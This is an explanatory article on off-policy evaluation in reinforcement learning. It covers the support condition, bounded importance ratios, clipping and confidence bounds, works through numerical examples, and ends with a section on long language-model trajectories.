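# Support overlap, bounded importance ratios and weight clipping in off-policy confidence intervals

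## How can logged data bound the value of a policy that was never run?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that estimate how well one decision rule would perform, using only records collected while a different rule was in use. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, but the same question comes up in medicine, advertising and economics. An off-policy confidence interval adds a range to the estimate and a guarantee about how often ranges built that way contain the right answer.

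A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, depending on what the decision-maker can observe. For example, a clinic might prescribe one drug to 70% of patients with certain symptoms and another drug to the rest. A program that picks adverts also follows a policy. Each episode of running a policy produces a trajectory, which records an observation, an action and a reward at each of up to T steps. The return G is the trajectory's total reward, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Because returns can come in any units, it is convenient to rescale G to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the smallest possible return and dividing by the width of the possible range. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over endlessly many episodes.

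The behaviour policy, β, produced the logged data, which consist of n trajectories. The evaluation policy, π, is the new one, and V is its value.

### Why not just run it?

We could estimate V by running π and averaging the returns, but π might be bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation by Thomas (2015), gives the example of a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow some treatment policy, and an analysis of past cases suggests a better one. If the analysis is wrong, trying the new policy could harm patients. Thomas therefore calls a new policy safe only if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it performs at least as well as the current one.

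Most applications are less dramatic and are motivated by money or by avoiding wasted effort. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, a 2026 paper, uses logs from ordinary A/B tests, which assign users to variants at random with fixed probabilities, to decide whether an adaptive experiment is worth launching and which candidate policy should run it. A survey from the same year, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, ranks off-policy evaluation as the most common inferential goal for data from an earlier deployment.

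*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) studies advert selection using a simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. At each of 20 steps, the policy receives 31 numbers describing the user and chooses between two classes of advert. A click earns a reward of 1. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory, or a click on roughly 0.38% of adverts. The new policy's true figure was about 0.086 clicks per trajectory, which the researchers knew only because they could run it a million times in the simulator.

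Two million trajectories logged under the old policy gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's value. This was a slight improvement over the old policy, but it might be too small to justify the cost of switching. Logging 3 million more trajectories under the old policy raised the bound to 0.0803. Neither bound used any data from the new policy. The users were simulated, so this demonstrates the method and is not a commercial result, but a real decision would also depend on whether existing logs justify replacing a known baseline with an untried alternative.

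### Importance sampling

Averaging the logged returns estimates the value of β rather than π. One remedy is to build a model of the environment and run π inside it, but any guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) points out that such methods typically need strong assumptions to offer statistical guarantees. Importance sampling needs no model and instead reweights the logged trajectories. A trajectory that is more likely under π than under β gets a weight above 1, and one that is less likely gets a weight below 1. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this older statistical technique to reinforcement learning.

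The derivation takes four lines. Write Pπ(h) for the probability that π produces trajectory h, and Pβ(h) for the probability that β does.

1. V = Σ Pπ(h) G(h), summing over every trajectory π can produce. This is the definition of an expected return.
2. V = Σ Pπ(h) G(h), summing over every trajectory β can produce. **This line uses the support condition.**
3. V = Σ Pβ(h) × [Pπ(h) / Pβ(h)] × G(h), over the same trajectories. This multiplies and divides by Pβ(h), which is safe because Pβ(h) is never zero in this sum.
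4. V = the mean of ρG under β, where ρ = Pπ(h) / Pβ(h).

Every step is algebra except the one from line 1 to line 2, which changes the set of trajectories in the sum. Adding trajectories that only β can produce doesn't change the total, because Pπ(h) is zero for them. But dropping trajectories that only π can produce removes their contribution to V, so the mean of ρG is too low if they have positive returns. The support condition prevents this by requiring that β could have taken every action π might take.

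So the value V of the policy that was never run equals the mean of the importance-weighted return ρG, where ρ is the importance ratio. Each logged trajectory gives one sample of ρG.

That would be useless if computing ρ required knowing how patients respond to drugs or how users respond to adverts. It doesn't. The probability of a trajectory is a long product: the chance of the opening observation, times the chance that the policy picks the first action, times the chance that the environment answers with a particular reward and next observation, times the chance of the second action, and so on. The environment's factors are identical under π and β, because the environment responds to the action and has no interest in which rule chose it. In the ratio they cancel, leaving

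ρ = [π(a₁|o₁) / β(a₁|o₁)] × [π(a₂|o₂) / β(a₂|o₂)] × … × [π(a_T|o_T) / β(a_T|o_T)],

where o stands for an observation, a for the action that followed it, and π(a|o) for the probability that π takes action a after observing o.

The cancellation does not need a Markov assumption (the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant about the past), because Chandak and colleagues carry it out with every environment factor depending on the entire history so far. It also holds when some of the state is hidden, provided the logged action probabilities are the true ones. It does require the environment to stay the same between logging and deployment. Thomas gives the examples of a robot that has worn down since the data was collected and of bacteria that have since become resistant to a treatment. In both cases the old environment factors no longer match the new ones, so they do not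 cancel.

Computing the importance ratios also requires their denominators, the probabilities with which β chose each logged action. Software can log this probability when it acts, and one number per step is enough, without the full policy. Human decision-makers leave no such record. An analyst can estimate the missing probabilities from the data. With full observability, the resulting estimate of V still converges to the truth as n grows, but it is biased at any finite n, and Chandak and colleagues concede that their coverage guarantee no longer holds.

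Thomas tested the construction on a toy problem, a four-by-four grid that an agent crosses in at most 100 moves. The behaviour policy moved at random and had a value of about 0.836, while the evaluation policy had a value of about 0.900. Over 500,000 random trajectories, the average importance-weighted return was 0.900, correct to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.261, even though their mean cannot exceed 1. The estimate is unbiased, which means it is correct on average over many data sets. But an analyst with a single data set of only a handful of trajectories would usually get an estimate that was far too low, and occasionally one that was far too high.

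### Coverage and width

Hence the interest in bounds. A lower confidence bound L is a number computed from the data such that

Pr(L ≤ V) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure rate the analyst will tolerate, often 0.05. An upper bound U satisfies the mirror-image statement, Pr(V ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ. A two-sided interval must satisfy both inequalities at once: Pr(L ≤ V ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ. The simplest way to get one is to compute each side with a failure rate of δ/2, since the chance that at least one side fails is then at most δ.

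Which of these an analyst wants depends on the decision. A lower bound above the old policy's value is a reason to deploy the new policy, and an upper bound below it is a reason to stop working on the new one. In the advert case, an upper bound under 0.0765 would have been enough to stop.

The 95% in a 95% lower bound refers to randomness in the data. If β generated fresh data sets over and over and the analyst recomputed the bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would lie at or below V. If the method returns 0.8 on one data set, that does not mean V is at least 0.8 with probability 95%. Thomas, who often met this misreading when presenting the work, explains that V is a fixed number, and so is the bound once the data are in, so the inequality between them is either true or false.

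An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the true value, and the interval is valid if its coverage is at least 1 − δ. Since G lies between 0 and 1, the interval from 0 to 1 contains V for any policy and any data, but it is uninformative. An analyst therefore also wants the interval to be narrow or, for a one-sided bound, wants the bound to be close to V. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats the interval as a check before deployment. A narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value suggests that deployment is safe, and a wide one means that the data cannot support a confident claim either way. This interpretation makes sense only if the interval is valid, and a narrow interval with poor coverage is worse than none because it can look like evidence that deployment is safe.

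Stronger validity guarantees generally require wider intervals, and researchers disagree about how much validity to give up for narrower ones. Thomas separates exact methods, whose coverage is at least 1 − δ at every sample size, from approximate methods, which rely on a convenient extra assumption, such as that an average is already normally distributed. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead.

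An experiment in Thomas's dissertation compared exact and approximate 95% lower bounds across a million trials. The samples came from a skewed distribution with a known mean of 100 and a heavy upper tail, resembling that of importance-weighted returns. A bound failed if it exceeded the true mean, which was allowed in up to 5% of trials. The two exact methods never failed, so their bounds were lower than they had to be. Student's t-test, which is approximate, had a failure rate below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. A version of the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate fresh data sets, stayed slightly above 5% at most sample sizes, and there is no general guarantee that the excess will stay small. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) reports that existing off-policy methods often fall significantly short of their stated coverage when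 the policy under evaluation keeps adapting as it runs.

### An example small enough to check by hand

In a simple example, a policy makes a single decision (T = 1) between two actions and earns a reward of 0 or 1. Action A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, and action B does so with probability 0.8. The behaviour policy β plays A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The evaluation policy π plays each with probability 0.5.

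The value of π is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The value of β is 0.206, since it nearly always plays the worse action. The importance ratio is 0.5 / 0.99, about 0.505, when the logged action is A, and 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 when it is B.

| Logged outcome | Probability under β | ρ | ρG | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, success | 0.198 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| A, failure | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |
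| B, success | 0.008 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 |
| B, failure | 0.002 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The last column sums to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which is V, as derived. But four fifths of that total comes from an outcome that occurs eight times in a thousand.

With 100 logged decisions, there is a 45% chance that the log contains no successful B. The average of ρG is then near 0.1. One successful B raises it to about 0.6, and two raise it to about 1.1, which is more than any policy could earn. Clipping limits values like that 50 by replacing every value above a threshold with the threshold. The variance of ρG is about 19.8, against 0.25 for the return of π, so estimating from this log takes roughly 79 times as many decisions as a direct trial of π to reach the same standard error.

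At this sample size, a textbook 95% interval around the average, using the normal approximation, covers the true value only about 55% of the time. In the unlucky 45% of logs, every value is either 0 or 0.505, so the sample varies little and the interval is narrow, running from roughly 0.06 to 0.14, far below 0.5. About four fifths of these logs contain no B at all, successful or not. In those logs every ratio is 0.505, although the mean of ρ under β is 0.99 × 0.505 + 0.01 × 50 = 1. This mismatch is a warning sign, but an analyst who looked only at the weighted returns would miss it.

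The example satisfies both conditions that off-policy intervals usually assume. The support condition requires β to give a non-zero probability to every action that π might take. The bounded-ratio condition requires β to give each of those actions a probability of at least some ε > 0, here 0.01, which puts a finite limit on ρ.

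## What goes wrong when the logged policy could never take an action?

In the running example, β plays the better action, B, only 1% of the time, so the estimate is noisy but still correct on average. If β never played B, the estimate would converge to the wrong value. More data would only make it look more precise, and the calculation would run without any error message.

### Actions and trajectories

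In symbols, the support condition is that π(a|o) > 0 implies β(a|o) > 0, for every observation o and action a.

The support requirement allows β to take actions that π never would, and trajectories containing them get a ratio of zero. π can also be deterministic. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, studies rules that treat the highest-scoring people until the budget runs out. Such a rule gives one action a probability of 1 for each person, and support holds as long as β sometimes takes that action for similar people.

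Importance sampling really relies on the same condition for whole trajectories: if π can produce a trajectory, β can too. The general name for this is absolute continuity, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, assume for any pair of distributions. The condition on actions implies it. The probability Pπ(h) is a product of environment factors and π's action probabilities, so if it is positive, every factor is positive. The environment factors are the same under β, and the support condition makes β's action probabilities positive as well. Hence Pβ(h) > 0. (The dissertation by Thomas prints this corollary with the implication reversed, but its later proofs use the direction given here.)

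The converse fails, because β may rule out an action in a situation that π never reaches. Suppose a clinic never gives a certain drug to patients with a particular complication, and the new policy would. If the new policy never leads to that complication, none of its trajectories are missing. Even the trajectory condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since a missing trajectory with a return of zero contributes nothing to V. But an analyst rarely knows in advance that an untried action will earn exactly zero. The action condition is more practical to check because it requires knowing only the two policies, not the environment.

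### Why there is no division by zero

β's probability is the denominator of the ratio, so it is natural to expect missing support to cause a division by zero. Thomas and colleagues point out that this can never happen. If β gives an action zero probability, the action is never in the log, so no one ever computes its ratio.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three items and therefore six possible rankings. The logging policy always shows the same ranking, which the new policy would show 10% of the time. The paper's table of importance ratios has one number, 0.1, and five undefined entries. A program that computes ratios from the log gets 0.1 for every record and never reaches the undefined entries, although the new policy would show those five rankings 90% of the time.

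In the extreme case, the log contains only actions that π would never take. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the estimate is then zero with zero variance, which looks like perfect precision.

### How large is the error?

The missing mass, m, is the probability that π produces a trajectory that β could never produce. It determines the mean of ρ under β:

1. Mean of ρ = Σ Pβ(h) × [Pπ(h) / Pβ(h)], summing over every trajectory β can produce.
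2. Mean of ρ = Σ Pπ(h), over the same trajectories.
3. Mean of ρ = 1 − m, because π's probabilities sum to 1 over all trajectories and this sum leaves out the missing ones.

Two lemmas in Thomas's dissertation show that the mean importance weight is exactly 1 with support and at most 1 without it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove the exact version of the second result for single decisions in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, where they call m the "support divergence".

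The same cancellation works with the return included:

Mean of ρG = V − Σ Pπ(h) G(h), where the sum covers the trajectories that only π can produce.

The shortfall is therefore m times π's average return on the missing trajectories. Tanaka and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for rankings and describe the bias as proportional to the number of unsupported rankings. But their formula weights each ranking by how often π would show it and by the reward it would receive, so unsupported rankings that π never shows add no bias.

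An appendix to the 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues shows that this error can only make the mean of ρG too low. Returns are never negative, so the sum subtracted from V in the formula cannot be negative either, and the mean of ρG is at most V. A valid lower bound on the mean of ρG is therefore also a valid lower bound on V. The theorem on clipped lower bounds uses this fact. A valid upper bound on the mean of ρG, however, may be below V.

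The argument depends on how returns are scaled. Importance sampling in effect gives every missing trajectory a return of 0, which is the worst possible return on a scale from 0 to 1 but the best on a scale from −1 to 0. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in an image-classification experiment from the first scale to the second, policies trained with plain importance weighting became much worse. In their worked example on the second scale, a policy worth −0.7 that puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions can look at least as good as one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data.

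The direction of the error also depends on the estimator. A popular variant, the self-normalised estimate, reduces the variance by dividing the sum of ρG by the sum of ρ instead of by n. Thomas gives an example with two outcomes, worth 0 and 1, where π produces each with probability 0.5 and β always produces the one worth 1. The true value is 0.5, but the self-normalised estimate converges to 1. The ordinary estimate converges to 0.5, which is correct here because the missing outcome is worth 0.

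### The running example without action B

If β instead plays A every time, the ratio for A becomes 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and A still succeeds 20% of the time.

| | β plays B 1% of the time | β never plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass m | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of ρ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of ρG | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value of π | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of β | 0.206 | 0.2 |

The shortfall is the missing mass times B's success rate, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With a million logged decisions, a textbook 95% interval runs from about 0.0996 to 0.1004. The new policy therefore appears half as good as the old one, but it is two and a half times as good.

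The comparison is even more lopsided when both policies are deterministic. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studies advert auctions in which the highest-scoring advert always wins. The ratio is 1 when the old and new rules choose the same advert and 0 when they differ. Every disagreement therefore counts as no click, so the new rule's estimate can never exceed the old rule's average, however bad the old rule was.

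### Can the log reveal a gap?

The mean of ρ should be 1, so one check is to average the logged ratios. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) does this with advertising data. In the example without B, the average is exactly 0.5, which correctly shows that half of π's behaviour is missing from the log.

But the average can also be low when support holds. In the original example, it was 0.505 in the logs that happened to contain no B. It differs from 0.5 only because β's probability of playing A is slightly different. An analyst can't tell from the average alone whether B was impossible or just hasn't come up yet.

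More data can eventually show whether support is missing, but the number of decisions needed can be large. Sachdeva and colleagues give a guarantee that depends on the smallest non-zero probability β gives to any action. If that probability is 0.01, their formula requires about 7.4 million decisions to put the average ratio within 0.05 of its true mean with 95% confidence. If it is 0.1, about 74,000 are enough. These figures are conservative; a normal approximation suggests roughly 37,000 decisions for the running example with B at 1%. The guarantee also requires knowing the smallest probability, which an analyst with doubts about support may not know.

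Long trajectories make the check much weaker. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that importance sampling needs a sample size of roughly e^L, where L is the average of log ρ over trajectories drawn from π, provided log ρ doesn't vary too much around that average. Their proof that smaller samples fail shows that the average of ρ will probably be well below 1 when n is far below e^L, even with full support. If each trajectory consisted of 20 independent copies of the running example's decision, e^L would be about 10¹⁴. That figure is very rough because of the spread of log ρ, but lowering the exponent by one standard deviation of log ρ still gives more than three billion trajectories.

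Thomas found an extreme case in the gridworld. In one cell, the evaluation policy π repeats a rewarding move with probability 0.993, while the behaviour policy β makes it with probability 0.340, so the ratio for one step is less than 3. But the trajectory that repeats this move until time runs out has probability about 0.5 under π and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under β. This trajectory supplies more than half of the mean of the importance-weighted return ρG, yet it never appeared in the samples. The support condition holds, but any log someone could realistically collect would look as if half of π's behaviour were missing.

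Errors in recording the logged probabilities can also move the average weight away from 1. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) describes verifying these probabilities as one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation. One of its tests compares how often an action appears with how often the logged probabilities imply that it should. In epidemiology, where analysts usually estimate the probabilities, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that an average weight far from 1 may indicate limited variation in treatment or a misspecified model. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) notes that there is no precise guideline for using this average to reject an estimate.

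Other common diagnostics can be worse. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) warns that the sample variance can look well behaved while the estimate is far too low. Effective sample size, (Σρ)² / Σρ², measures how evenly the weights are spread. In the example without B, every ratio is 0.5, so the effective sample size equals n, its maximum. Li finds that this measure ranks the risk of error reasonably well across different logging set-ups but only weakly among candidate policies within one log. Every action in Li's simulated logs has a probability of at least 0.02, so those results concern weak support and don't show that the measure can detect a complete gap.

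An analyst with access to the full behaviour policy can run a more direct check by adding up, at each logged observation, the probability that π gives to actions β rules out. For single decisions, the average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of m. For longer trajectories, the analyst must weight each sum by the product of the ratios from earlier steps, because π may reach that observation more or less often than β does. Large ratios then make this estimate noisy as well. β can reach every observation where π could first take an action β rules out, but the check covers only the observations that occurred in the log.

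If the log records only the probability of the action taken at each step, the analyst can check support only in some cases. A logged probability of 1 means that β never takes any other action at that observation, so support fails there if π ever would. If the logged probability is 0.99 and there are two actions, the other action has probability 0.01, so β can take both. With a thousand actions, the analyst can't tell which of the other 999 share the remaining 1%.

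### Where gaps come from

Many gaps in support are deliberate. Tanaka and colleagues explain that large industrial ranking systems often use deterministic policies because randomising over so many options is inefficient and risky. Sachdeva and colleagues note that a recommender with a large catalogue of films or music may give only a small percentage of its items any chance of appearing. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that items added after logging have no support.

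Medicine has similar rules. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke and are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs. It distinguishes such cases from those where a treatment was possible but no patient of a certain kind happened to receive it. A larger sample can fix only the second problem.

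*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) examines a coupon campaign at Mercari, an online marketplace, for customers who had signed up four days earlier and not yet bought anything. A model predicted how much a coupon would increase each customer's purchases, and a deterministic rule recommended coupons for the top 80%. The company wanted to know whether to offer more coupons. For a policy that offers everyone a coupon, the missing mass is 0.2, and the log contains no direct evidence about how the bottom fifth would respond to one.

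Narita and colleagues estimated the coupon's effect by comparing customers just above and just below the cut-off. These customers are similar, but the rule recommended coupons only for those above it. A simple comparison of all 89,486 customers suggested that those selected for coupons spent less than the others, by 17% of average spending. Near the cut-off, the coupon was estimated to increase spending by between 35% and 92% of the average, depending on how wide a range around the cut-off the researchers used. They attribute the reversal to the rule's tendency to select customers who were unlikely to buy.

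They also estimated that each extra dollar of coupon cost would bring in between $80 and $134 of purchases. Mercari takes a 10% commission, so it needs $10 of purchases per dollar of coupon cost to break even. The standard errors were large, ranging from $28 to $130, and with the narrowest neighbourhood the estimate was statistically compatible with a loss.

To extend its estimate from customers near the cut-off to everyone else, the method assumes that a coupon has the same average effect on all customers. This assumption fits poorly with Mercari's rule, which ranks customers by their expected response. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that without it their estimate applies only to customers at the cut-off. The evidence therefore supports lowering the cut-off slightly, but is much less informative about giving everyone a coupon.

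## Why do standard intervals need bounded ratios?

When support holds, the average of ρG converges to V. A confidence interval also needs a bound on how far that average is likely to be from V after n trajectories, and support alone doesn't provide one.

When the analyst knows an upper limit on ρG, the absence of large values in a log is evidence against a much higher mean. Suppose a log contains 100 weighted returns, none of them above 0.505. If ρ had no upper limit, an outcome with ρG = 9,000 and a probability of 0.0001 could add 0.9 to the mean, and 99% of such logs would not contain it. If the analyst knows that ρG never exceeds 50, an outcome needs a probability of at least 0.018 to add that much, and 84% of logs would include it.

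Lower bounds have the opposite problem. Because ρG is never negative, an outcome missing from the log can only add to the true mean, but a rare large value in the log can pull the sample average far above the true mean. The standard inequalities account for both kinds of error by using an upper limit on ρG, written b below.

### Why non-zero probabilities are not enough

Suppose a clinic's patients have severity scores x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy gives drug B with probability x/2, and the evaluation policy gives it with probability 0.5 regardless of severity. Every patient has some chance of receiving B, so support holds. But the ratio for a patient who receives B is 0.5 / (x/2) = 1/x, which has no upper limit. It is 100 at a severity of 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.0001.

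The same problem can arise when there are infinitely many possible actions. For example, β might draw a robot's steering correction from a normal distribution, while π uses the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. Both can produce any correction, but the ratio is e^(z − 1/2), which grows without limit as z increases, where z is the number of standard deviations the correction is above β's average.

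A third possibility is an endless series of behaviour policies. In the running example, suppose the logging software explores less and less, playing B with probability 1/2 on the first decision, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Each policy satisfies the support condition, and each weighted return has a mean of 0.5, the true value of π, so the average is unbiased at every sample size. But the expected number of Bs in an endless log is only 1, so B eventually stops appearing and the average converges to 0.1, the contribution from A alone.

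Thomas gives separate convergence theorems for data from one behaviour policy and data from many. Support is sufficient for one policy, but the theorem for many also requires every behaviour policy to give each action π might take a probability above the same ε > 0. This puts every weighted return between 0 and ε^−T, which limits the variance.

### A floor under the probabilities

Chandak and colleagues make the same requirement the first assumption of UnO, their universal off-policy estimator. ε can be unknown, but the same value must work for every observation, action and behaviour policy.

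At each step, π's probability of the chosen action is at most 1 and β's is at least ε, so the ratio is at most 1/ε. Multiplying over T steps gives ρ ≤ ε^−T, and since G is at most 1, the same limit applies to ρG. This limit can be loose. In the running example, where ε = 0.01, it is 100, but the largest ratio is 50 because π plays B only half the time.

With finitely many observations, actions and behaviour policies, the support condition guarantees the floor, which is the smallest number in a finite list of positive numbers. UnO's main text treats the sets of observations and actions as finite "for notational ease", so with one behaviour policy its first assumption adds nothing to the support condition. The assumption is stronger than the support condition when the set of observations, actions or behaviour policies is infinite.

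Even if the logging policy's probabilities have a floor, it may be unknown or tiny. That doesn't matter for proving that an estimate converges, but an analyst needs a value for b to compute an interval from it. An analyst with access to both policies can search for the largest ratio, as Thomas does with a numerical optimiser. This isn't possible with only the logged probabilities, because the smallest probability may belong to an action that never appeared in the log. The easiest solution is to build a known floor into the logging policy.

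UnO assumes a floor for convenience, although off-policy intervals don't inherently require one. According to an appendix to the paper, bounded ratios simplify both the convergence proofs and the construction of intervals, and the assumption is common in research and in applications. The appendix also lists ways to relax it, including clipping, which needs only absolute continuity.

The ratio can be bounded without a floor on β's probabilities. In the clinic example, if π gave drug B with probability x, the ratio for B would always be 2, even though β's probability of giving B still falls towards zero. Whether the ratio is bounded depends on how small β's probabilities are relative to π's.

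### Conditions between support and a bounded ratio

Some useful conditions between these two extremes restrict the moments of ρ, where the moment of order α is the mean of ρ^α under β. In the table below, each condition implies the ones above it. The last column lists versions of the clinic example in which β gives drug B with different probabilities, while π still gives it to half of all patients. Each version satisfies the condition in its row but not the one in the next row.

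| Condition | What it guarantees | β's probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The average converges to V, but possibly very slowly | e^(−1/x) / 2 |
| Finite moment of some order α > 1 | A rate of convergence, slower than 1/√n if α is below 2 | x/2 |
| Finite variance (α = 2) | A typical error that shrinks as 1/√n | √x / 2 |
| Bounded ratio | Intervals based on a known b | (0.02 + 0.98x) / 2 |

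For example, when β gives B with probability x/2, the ratio is 1/x and the second moment includes half the integral of 1/x from 0 to 1, which is infinite. The moment of order 1.5 is finite. When the probability is √x / 2 instead, the variance is finite, but the ratio is still unbounded. In the last row, β's probability never falls below 0.01, so the ratio never exceeds 50.

Researchers often express these conditions using Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. In its exponentiated form, the divergence of order α is

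d_α = (mean of ρ^α under β)^(1/(α−1)).

At order 2, d_2 is the mean of ρ². When support holds, this equals 1 plus the variance of ρ, so d_2 is finite exactly when the variance is. As α grows, the largest ratios dominate the mean, and in the limit d_∞ is the largest value ρ can take. As α approaches 1, d_α approaches e^L, which Chatterjee and Diaconis found to be the sample size that importance sampling needs. In the running example, the values at orders 1, 2 and infinity are about 5.0, 25.3 and 50.

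The UnO appendix describes its floor as equivalent to a finite divergence of order infinity. This equivalence is slightly too strong when there are infinitely many observations, because the ratio can then be bounded without a floor. The appendix adds that UnO's convergence results rely on finite variance, so a finite divergence of order 2 would be enough for them. UnO's intervals could also use methods based on other orders.

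### Where the limit enters the interval

A concentration inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The best known is Hoeffding's. For n independent values between 0 and b, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ sample average − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The only facts about the data that this formula uses are the average, the sample size and the limit. The margin is proportional to b/√n, so if b doubles, the same margin requires four times as many samples. In the running example, b = 50, so a margin of 0.1 with δ = 0.05 requires 50² × ln(20) / (2 × 0.1²), or about 375,000 logged decisions. A direct trial of π would need 150 decisions for the same margin, because its returns lie between 0 and 1.

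Most of that cost comes from assuming the worst. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the possibility that ρG takes the value 50 much more often than it does. The empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil, which Thomas also reviews, uses the sample variance s² to reduce this cost:

true mean ≥ sample average − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The limit b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as b/n. The other term still shrinks as 1/√n, but it now depends on the sample variance. If the sample variance is close to the true variance of 19.8, a margin of 0.1 in the running example requires about 22,000 decisions.

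The table extends the calculation to trajectories made of several independent copies of the decision, with G as the average reward.

| Steps | Limit b | Trajectories needed, Hoeffding | Trajectories needed, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 375,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 940 million | 700,000 |
| 5 | 312.5 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 41 billion |

Empirical Bernstein needs far fewer trajectories in every row, but the number still becomes impractical as the horizon grows. At five steps it is 41 billion, more than almost anyone could collect.

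The last term accounts for large values that are missing from the sample and so don't contribute to the sample variance. As the running example showed, an interval based on the sample variance alone can be narrow and wrong when the log contains no successful B. With n = 100 and b = 50, the last term is about 4.3, which pushes the lower bound below zero, where it is uninformative but valid.

Empirical Bernstein can also be worse than Hoeffding when the data come from several behaviour policies. It applies the same upper limit to every value, so one badly matched policy can make the interval from an otherwise good data set too wide to be useful. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, one of which can reach 100 while the others can't exceed 0.1. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 1.2 and the last term of empirical Bernstein is about 8.7. (The dissertation prints 0.01 for Hoeffding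 because its expression has an extra division by n.)

### Long trajectories

Even when the behaviour policy gives every action a reasonably high probability at each step, the bound on the importance ratio over a whole trajectory can be too large to be useful. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) gives the example of a behaviour policy that takes every action with probability above 0.1. After ten steps, the weighted return can be on the order of 10¹⁰, even though returns lie between 0 and 1. With that range, getting a confidence bound within 0.1 of the estimate at δ = 0.05 would take about 1.5 × 10²² trajectories with Hoeffding's inequality and at least 860 billion with empirical Bernstein.

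In Thomas's gridworld, β picks each of four moves with probability 0.25, the highest minimum probability that four actions allow. Over 100 steps, the upper limit on ρG is 8.9 × 10⁵⁹, although the largest observed value is about 68. With 500,000 trajectories, the last term of the empirical Bernstein inequality is about 10⁵⁵, so the lower bound on a value between 0 and 1 is roughly −10⁵⁵. The ratios are bounded and the analyst knows the limit, but it is too large to give a useful interval.

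Thomas doubts that a more careful calculation could give a much smaller limit, because a good policy could repeat one rewarding move for about 96 steps, which would produce both a ratio of around 4⁹⁶ and a high return.

A variant called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. It made the gridworld estimates much less variable, with the 500,000 values running from about 0.8 to 1.6, but the theoretical limits were still about ±10⁵⁸. An interval that depends on the theoretical range therefore gets almost no benefit from the lower variability.

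Some of this growth is unavoidable for any unbiased estimator. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* proves a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator in environments where observations and actions are discrete and the analyst cannot assume that two different histories lead to the same state. In this bound, each step contributes the randomness of the environment at that step, multiplied by the square of the importance ratio so far.

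If the running example's decision is repeated T times and only the last one earns a reward, this minimum variance is 0.16 × 25.25^T, or about 4 for one decision, 102 for two and 1.6 million for five. For one decision, that is about a fifth of the 19.8 for plain importance sampling, so a better estimator is worthwhile, but the variance still grows exponentially with T. An analyst can avoid this growth only by knowing more about the environment, for example that many histories lead to the same state.

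### Long outputs from language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models, and it produces some of the longest trajectories in use. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word). *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) uses sequences of 32,000 tokens in one of its estimates. If the ratio at each token were only 1.001, the ratio for a whole sequence of that length would be about 8 × 10¹³.

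The ratios differ from 1 because the model that generated the text is not quite the one being updated. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VESPO* that the text may come from an earlier version of the model, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. They note that small per-token differences compound, so the variance of the whole-sequence ratio grows exponentially with length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that, in practice, a few samples with large ratios can dominate the average for a whole batch.

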